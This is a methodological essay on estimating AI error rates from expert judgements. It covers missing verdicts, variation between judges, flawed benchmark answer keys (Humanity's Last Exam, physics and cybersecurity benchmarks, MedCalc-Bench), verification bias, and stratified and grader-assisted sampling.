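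### How many errors could the gaps hide?

Calculating the widest possible range for the false-positive rate requires no assumption about why answers are missing. If the FBI/Ames organizers assigned each of the 173 examiners 20 non-matching bullet sets in the first round, as Khan and Carriquiry estimate, they assigned 3,460 sets in total. The published analysis includes 2,842 of them, with 20 false positives. The rate for all 3,460 would be 0.6% if examiners had got every missing set right and 18.4% if they had got every missing set wrong.

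Khan and Carriquiry showed by simulation that an error rate much higher than the published 0.7% could produce the same published results. They gave 163 imaginary examiners error rates below 0.7% and the other ten error rates between 55% and 60%. Each wrong answer had an 87% chance of going missing. The visible answers contained 20 errors, a rate of 0.7%, and the errors were spread across examiners just as in the published summary: 163 examiners made none, five made one and five made two or more. The full set of answers contained about 125 errors, a rate of 3.6%.

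Khan and Carriquiry do not claim that this happened, and data that the FBI researchers released later make it look unlikely. In the first round, 59 of the 173 examiners returned half of their items and the rest returned everything. If examiners had been skipping comparisons they found difficult, the missing items would have been more scattered. Every false positive came from an examiner with no missing items, whereas some of the simulated errors came from examiners with missing items.

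Judging from the released data, the published rate could even be slightly too high. The 59 examiners who returned half of their items judged roughly 590 non-matching bullet sets and made no false positives. If they had done equally well on the other half, the overall rate would have been about 0.6%. Their lack of false positives may be luck, since they judged only about a fifth of the bullets and ten people made all 20 errors. Some of them may also have looked at the second packet, found it hard and put it aside. The data also contain no information about the 83 or more people who agreed to take part but never returned a packet.

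In a second paper, Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, tried to estimate the missing errors in the palm-print study. Their model gives each examiner three probabilities: p of making an error on an item, π₁ of answering an item that he or she would get right, and π₂ of answering one that he or she would get wrong. The probability of a blank is then

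p(1 − π₂) + (1 − p)(1 − π₁)

In the model, each of the three probabilities varies between examiners according to a beta distribution. Assuming that answering is unrelated to being right gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.5%. Allowing π₁ and π₂ to differ raises the estimate to 8.4%, with a 95% interval of 7.2% to 9.7%. Also treating inconclusive answers as missing raises it to 28.4%.

The narrow intervals understate the uncertainty. The more flexible model was hard to fit, so Khan and Carriquiry fixed the shapes of the beta distributions at the values that best explained the observed answers. In the 8.4% version, those values imply that an average examiner answers about 60% of the comparisons they would get right and 1% of those they would get wrong. The model therefore estimates about 400 hidden errors from 12 visible ones.

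The fit depends partly on all 12 errors having come from examiners who decided most of their items. But these examiners made at least three quarters of all the decisions, so most of the errors would have come from them anyway. Khan and Carriquiry believe that information about the examiners and the items would lower the high estimates. They recommend giving courts the results of both models, which seems reasonable if courts understand that 0.5% and 8.4% follow from different assumptions about the blanks and that the true rate may lie outside that range.

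### Who judges AI answers

A forensic study needs typical examiners because it measures how often examiners err. In most AI evaluations, experts are there to identify the AI's errors, so their accuracy matters more than whether they are typical. An evaluator can reasonably screen out candidates who do badly at judging answers already known to be right or wrong. Evaluators still need typical experts to compare an AI system with ordinary professionals, and to decide whether a fault is serious enough to count as an error by the profession's standards.

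How a panel is recruited affects which population it represents. First Proof, the test of research mathematics, chose its referees from experts whom the problems' contributors had suggested. Nomination is a good way to find the few people who can follow a specialized proof, but these referees could represent only specialists close to the contributors' own work, not mathematicians in general. Contributors may also be inclined to suggest people who share their idea of what a complete proof looks like.

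Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed the skin images that AI classifiers had got wrong. Their errors are strong evidence that the images were difficult, but comparing an AI system with these six would not show how the system compares with the doctor a patient is likely to see. The two annotators who coded chatbot replies for endorsement came from a professional counselling programme. They could represent people with similar training, but two are too few to show how much such people differ.

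AI evaluations lose experts too. When ProofCouncil's builders sent its work on 30 open problems to the researchers who had posed them, 21 replied. The 30% nonresponse rate is about the same as in the forensic studies. Researchers may have ignored obviously bad proofs, or they may have been busy checking good ones. The BMJ's 1998 trial of planted weaknesses also had many nonresponders, with only 221 of 420 reviewers returning a report.

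Missing verdicts are easier to replace in an AI evaluation than in a forensic study, because another judge can grade a skipped AI answer, while nobody else can reveal what a forensic examiner would have decided. If there are too many gaps to fill, the evaluator can fill a random sample of them. Suppose judges return verdicts on 160 of 200 answers and find 10% wrong. The evaluator then pays other experts to grade a random 20 of the 40 missing answers, and they find 25% wrong. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25%, or 13%. This works only if the replacement experts grade the difficult answers, which they may also be tempted to skip.

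Payment affects who joins and how they judge. Grading 300 answers at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, which a busy surgeon is unlikely to spare at any fee the evaluator can afford. A fixed fee per answer rewards speed, and a bonus for every error found rewards false alarms. An hourly rate avoids both incentives, although it costs more when judges are slow. A payment for finishing the whole assignment should reduce blanks, but it may encourage a tired judge to rush the last few answers.

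Judges and organizers may also have a stake in the result. OpenAI released both HealthBench and GDPval, which it uses to test its own models, much as the FBI paid for and helped to run the study of firearms examiners. An expert who consults for an AI company may be lenient, and one who fears being replaced may be harsh. Hiding which system wrote each answer, as First Proof did, prevents judges from favoring one company over another, but they can still be too lenient or too harsh toward AI in general. Evaluators should ask judges to declare their interests and report whether those with a stake gave different verdicts.

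Experts may now also ask an AI system to do the judging for them. Suppose three of ten judges secretly paste the answers into the same chatbot and copy its verdicts, so all three submit identical verdicts. If the chatbot's strictness varies as much as a person's would, the average of all ten is only as precise as an average of about six independent judges. If the chatbot is also the system being tested, its verdicts may be too generous, since language models in the German study of medical flashcards tended to grade their own answers leniently.

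A ban on AI help is hard to enforce when judges work from home. First Proof did most of its grading at a two-day meeting, which makes secret AI use harder. An evaluator can also include wrong answers that popular chatbots are known to accept, to help catch judges who rely on them. Alternatively, the evaluator can allow AI help openly and test each judge and the software together. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that medical AI devices are often evaluated this way, with clinicians using them.

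Readers of an evaluation can assess its expert panel only if the evaluator describes it. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review of radiology research, found that 40 of 51 studies (78%) described the experience of the people who read the scans and 31 (61%) described specific training for the task. An AI evaluation should report both, along with how many experts the organizers invited, how many accepted, how many failed a screening test and how many finished.

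### Judges are a sample too

If an evaluator wants the result to hold for other competent judges, the panel is a sample of judges, just as the test questions are a sample of questions. Psychologists learned to treat the words in their experiments as a sample too. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. Those nouns may have been easy ones. Testing another 400 people on the same words would make the difference look more certain without showing that it holds for other nouns and verbs.

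E. B. Coleman raised this problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made it well known, according to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. An analysis treats a fixed effect as specific to the words or people in the study, and a random effect as a draw from a larger population. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson found in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that tests which allow for only one source of variation can, in extreme cases, report nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as intended.

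AI evaluators run the same risk with judges. Suppose J judges each grade the same I answers, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. The variance of the measured error rate is

Variance = σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / I + σ²ⱼᵤ𝒹ᵍₑ / J + σ²ᵣₑₛ / (I × J)

The item variance reflects how much answers differ in the share of judges who would call them wrong. The judge variance reflects how much judges differ in strictness, meaning the share of answers they call wrong. The residual covers whatever is specific to one judge looking at one answer, including slips. Adding answers shrinks the item and residual terms but leaves the judge term unchanged.

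If strictness has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the judge term for five judges is 0.1²/5, or 0.002. Its square root is 4.5 points, so the standard error can't fall below 4.5 points however many answers the five judges grade. The table shows the standard error when judges call 20% of answers wrong on average, with an item variance of 0.09 and a residual variance of 0.06:

| Judges | Answers graded by each | Total verdicts | Standard error |
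|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 points |

Twenty judges grading 100 answers each give a more precise result than five judges grading 1,000 each, even though the twenty produce only 2,000 verdicts and the five produce 5,000. An evaluator who treated the five judges' verdicts as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points, about an eighth of the correct figure.

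Real judges may differ less than this. Physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variation on HealthBench, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points in strictness. With five such physicians, the standard error would be at least 2.9 points. This minimum would probably be higher in fields without HealthBench's written criteria. An evaluator with only five judges also can't estimate their variation well, because one unusually strict judge can change the estimate a great deal.

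The judge term disappears if the evaluator cares only about these particular judges. A hospital whose three pharmacists must approve every AI-written prescription may want to know only how often those three object. Adding judges reduces only the error caused by chance differences between them. If every available expert is too lenient, a larger panel will estimate the AI's error rate more precisely, but the estimate will still be too low.

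Forensic researchers have tried to account for both kinds of variation. In *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, Hendricks and Neumann (2019) reanalyzed the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, allowing each examiner to have different error rates. They simulated the study a million times with different rates and gave most weight to the simulations that resembled the real results. Their interval for the share of matching pairs that examiners wrongly excluded after judging the latent print good enough for an identification was 0% to 6.03%, compared with a standard interval of 3.55% to 4.25%.

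The standard interval is too narrow because it treats all the decisions as independent, but the new one must be too wide. It includes rates close to zero, at which the 450 false exclusions examiners made would be practically impossible. The simulations apparently matched the real results too loosely. The method also estimated a false-identification rate of nearly zero for an examiner who had made two false identifications, while its highest estimate was for an examiner who had made only one. Hendricks and Neumann acknowledge that their simulation may be too coarse for individual examiners, partly because it ignores the difficulty of the items.

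Items can differ as much as people do. Cuellar and colleagues point out that examiners in the FBI/Ames study correctly eliminated from 26% to 86% of non-matching cartridge-case comparisons, depending on which of 27 Beretta pistols of the same model was involved. When Cuellar and colleagues allow for differences between guns, the upper limit of their 95% interval for the false-positive rate on cartridge cases is at least 18%, compared with the published 1.57%.

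The 18% figure is close to a worst case. The 37 guns can form at most 18 pairs with no gun in common, and an exact 95% interval for 18 independent trials without an error extends to 18.5%. That calculation would be right if the pair of guns alone determined whether examiners made a false identification. But false identifications seldom recurred when the same or other examiners saw the same specimens again, so much of the variation must have other causes, and the correct upper limit is probably well below 18%.

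### Dividing the answers among the judges

Radiologists face the same problem when they test a new type of scan, because the result depends on both the patients and the doctors who read the images. They use multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several readers interpret many cases and the analysis allows for variation among readers and cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this design before some imaging products reach the market. The readers should resemble those who will use the product and should not know which patients are ill. They see the cases in random order, often with at least a month between two readings of the same case to make them less likely to remember it.

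Even these studies have few readers. The systematic review found a median of six, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. If strictness varied between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average across six readers would have a standard error of at least 4.1 points.

In a crossed design, every reader interprets every case. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes this as the most common design and the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases. People evaluating AI, however, usually have plenty of answers and too little expert time. In a nested design, each answer goes to only one judge, so the panel covers more answers with the same work. With the variances used above, the standard error is 5.5 points if five judges all grade the same 100 answers, and 4.8 points if each judge grades a different 100.

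In a nested design, where each answer goes to only one judge, the evaluator cannot tell whether a judge who finds many errors is strict or happened to receive bad answers. The evaluator also cannot tell whether two judges would agree on the same answer. Random assignment is essential, because judges who choose which answers to grade may pick the easy ones.

When two AI systems are compared using the same judges, a strict judge lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels out. If a separate panel of five judges grades each system, and strictness again has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is at least 6.3 points, even with unlimited answers. A ten-point gap between the systems could then easily come from the choice of judges.

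A nested study, in which each reader interprets different cases, can still make fair comparisons. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate scans among 16 readers, 30 each. Every reader interpreted 15 scans with AI help and 15 without, then switched conditions four weeks later. The study could therefore compare each reader's results on the same scans with and without AI, and it covered many more patients than one reader could have managed.

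Partly overlapping assignments are often the best compromise. In the German flashcard study, all ten physicians judged 200 shared questions and two judged each of the rest. This took 9,200 question assessments before any tie-breaking votes, compared with 38,000 for a fully crossed design. The shared questions show how strict each physician is, and the others enlarge the sample. If a judge calls 30% of the shared answers wrong and the panel average is 20%, the evaluator can allow for those ten points when interpreting the judge's other verdicts. With a residual variance of 0.06, an estimate of that judge's strictness from 200 shared answers would have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

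Specialization limits how many proofs any two referees can both judge. An expert on random equations may be unable to referee a proof in combinatorics, so a test like First Proof needs different referees for different problems. If AI systems fail more often in one field, the problems there may be harder or the referees stricter. To tell which, the organizers would need some proofs that referees from both fields can judge, or proofs in each field with known errors.

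## Wrong answer keys and selective checking

A good panel can still produce a misleading error rate if it examines only some of the answers. Because expert time is scarce, evaluators often have a program grade every answer against a key and ask experts to review only those marked wrong. The experts find the correct answers that the program marked wrong, but never see the wrong answers that it marked correct.

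A failed answer may be the fault of the model, the grader or the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave no credit because it compared how the expressions were written. Another question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three options, but gave neither a distance nor a speed. The model replied that the time could not be determined, and the grader failed it because the key was 33 nanoseconds. The model itself was at fault on a third question, which asked for the sum of three numbers that it first had to work out. It found all three correctly but then added their reciprocals.

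Sometimes a benchmark reports a score for a model that never answered the questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words), but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. The grading program then searched the error messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

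Wrong answer keys cause a larger share of measured errors as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's keys are wrong and a model's answers never match them. If the model misses half of the other questions, the wrong keys cause about a tenth of its measured errors. If it misses only 2% of the other questions, the wrong keys cause 72%.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that now has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized it and offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. The team's later paper in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), explains that the organizers accepted a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong.

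That filter removes easy questions but keeps nearly every question with a wrong key, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80 of the other 95. Twenty questions remain, and the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 25%. Expert reviewers could have caught the wrong keys, but the organizers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

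In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, announced that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted directly with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which only about five atoms have ever existed. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published inventories of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

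The benchmark team ran its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. Several reviewers looked at these questions, and each question's author could reply to objections. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the key but that the others had missed. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question, the rate would have been 25%. That is close to FutureHouse's 29% (interval 25.3% to 32.7%), so the rule for counting disagreement probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

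Neither rule is clearly right. Counting every dissent includes reviewers' mistaken objections, but authors who can reply have an interest in defending their questions and may talk a reviewer out of a valid objection.

The team also argued that outside reviewers had misunderstood some multiple-choice questions, which ask only for the most plausible of the options, and had looked for evidence that the answer was right in general. It added that other answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to find in the literature. This second defense is weaker because if only the contributor can confirm an answer, the key is one person's opinion, and an AI that disagrees with it may be right.

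The team estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. It recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, removed or revised the types of question that caused problems, and repeated the audit on 200 new questions. If the estimate is based on about 200 questions, its Wilson interval is 11% to 21%.

The largest re-examination was *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It sorted all 2,500 questions into 668 verified without changes, 1,143 revised, and 689 left as uncertain. More than 668 questions (27%) had correct keys, because the revised group includes questions where only the explanation of the answer needed fixing, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain group may also include questions with correct keys, because the researchers left a question there unless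 they had positive evidence that it was sound.

The score changes give a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. On text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the key, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, now an old model, rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set, because the 10-point gain on the full set is about 26% of the 38-point gain on the changed questions. The same calculation also gives 26% for four of the other six models with published figures, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

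That 26% only approximates the share of wrong keys, because some of the changes only repaired notation and some of the uncertain questions may have wrong keys too. A complete report would therefore give bounds. The method could also have missed errors. Several AI models attempted each question, and Zhai and colleagues looked more closely at questions that strong models kept failing, so they were less likely to notice a wrong key if the models gave the same wrong answer.

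### An audit of six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, published the most detailed attempt to sort out whose errors a benchmark is counting. In September 2026 they reported on 308 cases from six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Experts blamed 194 (63%) on the question or its key, 95 (31%) on the grader and only 19 (6%) on the model. The table gives the number of cases blamed on each, with GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over several attempts before and after correction:

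| Benchmark | Question or key | Grader | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

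The corrections can also change which model looks best. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro before the audit and level with it afterwards. The grader had apparently penalized the way GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its formulas.

The total of 308 comes from two kinds of audit. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed every question they could cover, whether or not GPT-5.6 Sol had failed it, and had no record of the original grader's verdicts. For the other four benchmarks, they saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts per question on two of these benchmarks and one attempt on the other two. These four benchmarks supplied 250 cases. Experts attributed 143 of them to the question or answer key, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model.

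The count of 19 model errors is probably too low, because a question with a flaw, such as a wrong answer key, counted only against the benchmark even if the model's answer was also wrong. The model therefore did not necessarily answer all 194 flawed questions correctly.

Two physics PhD students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions and disagreed on 56 (28.6%), which a third reviewer settled. Most of these disputes were about whether to blame the question or the grader. In 22 of the 56, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Even if all 22 had been settled against the model, it would have been responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%), so the disagreement doesn't change the main finding. However, the reviewers all saw a preliminary review written by an AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

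The corrected scores are less certain than the finding that the benchmarks have many faults. For the four benchmarks where experts reviewed only failures, Ansari and colleagues dropped the flawed questions and retested the models on the rest. In the audited run, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 98 of the 202 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the experts dropped 86 of those 98. Dropping any 86 of its failures, flawed or not, would have raised its pass rate in that run from 51% to 90%. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the dropped questions correctly, so the questions were not simply beyond its ability. This is a fair point, but they do not report how often the model solved them.

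The choice of questions also favors GPT-5.6 Sol over its rivals. The experts removed flawed questions that it had failed, while flawed questions that only another model had failed stayed in the test and still lowered that model's score.

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives stronger evidence because experts repaired flawed questions where they could. They kept 49 of the 50 questions and repaired 29 of those. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose by 26 points after the repairs, with the same grader used before and after. A typical repair added a missing assumption, and Ansari and colleagues say the repairs did not make the physics easier.

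CritPt's official answers are secret, so the experts worked out their own for 56 of its 70 questions. On the original wording of those 56, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the experts' answers, but its official score on all 70 was 32.3%. Even if every answer officially marked correct was among the 56, its official score on them would be only 40%. Most of the gap must come from either the official process failing many correct answers or the experts' answer keys accepting many wrong ones. The first seems more likely, because Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the questions and reported 88.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

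### Verification bias

On the four benchmarks where experts reviewed only failures, nobody audited the 252 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Some of those passes may be undeserved, for instance where the model's answer matches an incorrect key. Auditing only failures can therefore lower a model's measured error rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

Checking only the answers marked wrong causes verification bias, the distortion that arises when the chance of being checked depends on the result being checked. Suppose a program grades 1,000 answers and marks 200 of them wrong. Experts check all 200 and find that 120 are correct, leaving 80 errors, which suggests an error rate of 8%. They then check a random 100 of the other 800 answers and find five wrong. If 5% of all 800 are wrong, the program missed 40 errors, so the total is 120 and the error rate is 12%.

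Medical researchers met this problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests. Patients with a suspicious scan usually have a biopsy, while those with a clear scan usually don't, so the missed cancers never enter the data. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It divides the cases into groups by test result, estimates the share of disease in each group from the patients whose diagnosis was verified, and weights each group by its true size. For AI answers, the groups are the grader's verdicts:

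error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of all answers in group i, and eᵢ is the share of checked answers in that group that experts find wrong. In the example, the error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. The same formula works if the grader gives a score instead of a verdict, with one group for each range of scores.

Begg and Greenes were mainly interested in the accuracy of the test itself, which selective checking distorts even more. Among the 300 checked answers, the program caught 80 of 85 errors, a sensitivity of 94%. After weighting, it caught 80 of 120, or 67%. The raw figures also understate its specificity. The program passed only 95 of the 215 correct answers that were checked (44%), but about 760 of the 880 correct answers among all 1,000 (86%). An evaluator who used the raw figures would therefore think that the program catches nearly every error and raises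 far too many false alarms.

The correction assumes that, within each group, wrong answers are as likely to be checked as correct ones, which a random sample ensures. If experts choose which passed answers to inspect, they will probably pick ones that look suspicious, and the estimate will be too high. The formula also doesn't correct for errors that the experts overlook.

Even with a random sample, the estimate depends heavily on a few errors found in the large group. The Wilson interval for five errors in 100 answers runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the 800 passed answers could contain between 17 and 90 missed errors. The overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 17%, even though experts checked every flagged answer. Evaluators can reduce that uncertainty by choosing how many answers to sample from each group, a design called stratified sampling. If experts check none of the passed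 answers, the error rate in the example could be anywhere from 8% to 88%, and no formula can narrow that range.

The physics audit checked only failed questions. Across its four audits, which drew on 502 questions in total, experts blamed the model for 12 failures, or 2.4% of the total. If the model also made errors on 5% of the 252 questions it passed, there would be about 13 more errors, and the rate would roughly double. The true number may be much smaller, because a wrong answer seldom matches a correct key by accident. Checking a random sample of 50 passed questions would have given some idea of how many errors were missed.

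### When software chooses what the experts see

Audits of answer keys have the same problem when auditors check only the keys that AI models disagree with. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the AI models with readable answers gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They flagged 1,140 questions this way, and an automated verifier checked 998 of them by searching official security databases.

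The verifier found that the key was wrong and the models were right on 238 questions, or 23.8% of those it checked. For example, one question asked for the length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The key was 60 bytes, and most of the models correctly answered 52. The verifier found that the key was right on 653 questions (65.4%) and that both were wrong on 16, and it reached no decision on 91. The models were therefore usually wrong when most of them agreed with one another and disagreed with the key. Two people reviewed 50 of the verifier's decisions and confirmed 46.

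Berriche and colleagues say that 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not the share of wrong keys in the benchmarks. The verifier found 254 wrong keys, or 0.5% of all 48,662 questions, but nobody checked the 47,522 questions without a flag. If 1% of those have wrong keys, there are another 475, and the overall rate is 1.5%. Models that learned from the same faulty web page as a question's author will agree with the wrong key, so the question won't be flagged. Checking a random sample of unflagged questions would have let Berriche and colleagues estimate the rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

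AI helped both to write and to audit the answer key for MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark that asks models to calculate clinical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a written case history. Its developers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each history and scripts to do the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin in one case, and that one script counted the same item twice. Another question asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

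Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answer to each of the 1,047 test questions without seeing the key. Their answers agreed closely enough to give a result for 887 questions. For 286 of these, the result either differed from the key by more than 5% or indicated that the question had no answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the keys (286 of 1,047) are likely to be wrong.

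Physicians then calculated their own answers to 50 of the 286 disputed questions. Their answers matched the original key on ten (20%) and the AI result on 37 (74%). If the original key is wrong on 80% of all 286, then 229 of the keys are wrong, which is 22% of the test. The 286 may include fewer wrong keys than that, because Ye and colleagues picked the 50 from the cases where the AI and the key disagreed most. But the other 761 questions must contain some wrong keys too. They include 160 on which the copies of Gemini could not agree, and these are probably harder than average. "At least 27%" is therefore too confident, though the true rate could easily be that high.

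Ye and colleagues did weight their results back to the whole test when estimating the average size of the errors. On the 50 questions, the original keys differed from the physicians' answers by 72.7% on average. Ye and colleagues applied that figure to all 286 disputed questions and assumed that the original keys were perfect on the other 761, which gives an average error of nearly 20% across the test. This calculation has the same form as Begg and Greenes's correction, except that it assumes the error on the 761 questions instead of measuring it. That assumption lowers the estimate, but treating the 50 most disputed questions as typical of all 286 raises it, so it isn't clear whether 20% is too high or too low.

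Wrong keys can also damage models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model to match the original keys and another to match the recalculated ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the original keys scored 13.5 points lower.

In one mathematics study, experts examined only the answers that an AI verifier had passed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent based on Google's Gemini on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The agent's verifier left 212 candidate solutions for mathematicians to examine. Of the 200 that they could clearly grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question as Erdős had meant it. The remaining 50 solved an unintended and usually trivial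 reading of the problem.

Here the experts saw only the solutions that the AI verifier had passed, the opposite of the physics audit. The 68.5% is a fair error rate for someone who receives only those solutions, though it rises to 93.5% if solving the wrong version of a problem counts as an error. It doesn't measure the error rate of the agent's unfiltered attempts, which is presumably higher. The verifier may also have rejected some correct solutions, so the agent may have produced more than the 13 known successes. To estimate how many correct solutions were rejected, the mathematicians would have had to read a random sample of the rejected attempts, most of which were probably wrong.

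## Estimating an error rate from few expert judgements

Suppose a hospital group's chatbot has answered 10,000 questions about medicines, and the group's pharmacists have time to check 200 of the answers. They can estimate the error rate more precisely by choosing carefully which answers to check, or by combining their verdicts with those of an automated grader that has read all 10,000. They can also use the agreement between judges to estimate how often each judge is wrong. The first two methods assume the pharmacists' verdicts are correct, so any errors the pharmacists miss have to be dealt with separately.

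### Choosing which answers to check

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. If a share p of the n checked answers is wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 answers and an error rate of 15%, that is 2.5 percentage points. The number of unchecked answers hardly matters, so a sample of 200 from a million answers would be almost as precise as a sample of 200 from a much smaller set.

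A stratified sample divides the answers into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose a program flags 1,200 of the 10,000 answers as risky. Unknown to the pharmacists, 850 of the flagged answers are wrong, and so are 650 of the other 8,800. If they check 100 answers from each group, they will find about 71 errors among the flagged answers and 7 among the rest. The raw error rate is 78 out of 200, or 39%, because flagged answers make up half the sample but only 12% of the population.

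Weighting each group by its true size corrects this, as it does for selective checking. Each flagged answer represents 12 answers and each of the others represents 88, so the estimated number of errors is 71 × 12 + 7 × 88 = 1,468, or 14.7%.

It is tempting to spend most of the experts' time on the suspicious answers, but this can make the estimate worse than a simple random sample would:

| Flagged answers checked | Other answers checked | Standard error |
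|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 200 | | 2.5 points |
| 24 | 176 | 2.1 points |
| 38 | 162 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 points |
| 150 | 50 | 3.3 points |

When the pharmacists check only 50 of the unflagged answers, each one represents 176, and a single extra error raises the estimate by 1.8 points. The most efficient plan is to check a number of answers in each group proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its error rate. Evaluators have to guess p in advance. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as they sample randomly within each group and use the right weights. Concentrating on flagged answers still makes sense when the aim is to find and fix errors.

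### Combining experts with an automated grader

Survey statisticians use double sampling when a good measurement is expensive and a poor one is cheap. They take the cheap measurement on every item and the expensive one on a random subset, then use that subset to correct the total calculated from the cheap measurements. AI researchers now usually call a version of this method "prediction-powered inference".

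Suppose the program that flagged 1,200 answers is an automated grader, so by its count 12% of the answers are wrong. The pharmacists check a simple random sample of 200 answers. They find 13 errors that the grader passed and reject 7 of its flags. They disagree with the grader on 20 answers (10%), but their error count is six higher, which is 3 percentage points of the sample. Adding this difference to the grader's 12% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

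To get the standard error, score each answer +1 if only the pharmacist calls it wrong, −1 if only the grader does, and 0 if they agree. The variance of these scores is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991, so

standard error = √(0.0991/200 + 0.12 × 0.88/10,000) ≈ 2.2 points

The pharmacists' 200 verdicts alone would give 2.5 points, and they would have to check about 250 answers to reach 2.2 without the grader.

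The grader helps because it shows whether the sample was unlucky. If it had flagged 14% of the 200 sampled answers but only 12% of the whole set, the sample probably contained a higher share of bad answers than the whole set does. If the pharmacists had found 17% of the sample wrong, their verdicts alone would give an estimate of 17%. Adding the 3-point gap between the pharmacists and the grader to the grader's 12% would still give a corrected estimate of 15%.

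A poor grader can do more harm than good. In this example, the combined estimate would be less precise than the pharmacists' verdicts alone if the grader disagreed with them on more than about 12.6% of answers. The remedy is to give the grader a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (grader's rate on all answers) + experts' rate on the sample − λ × (grader's rate on the sample)

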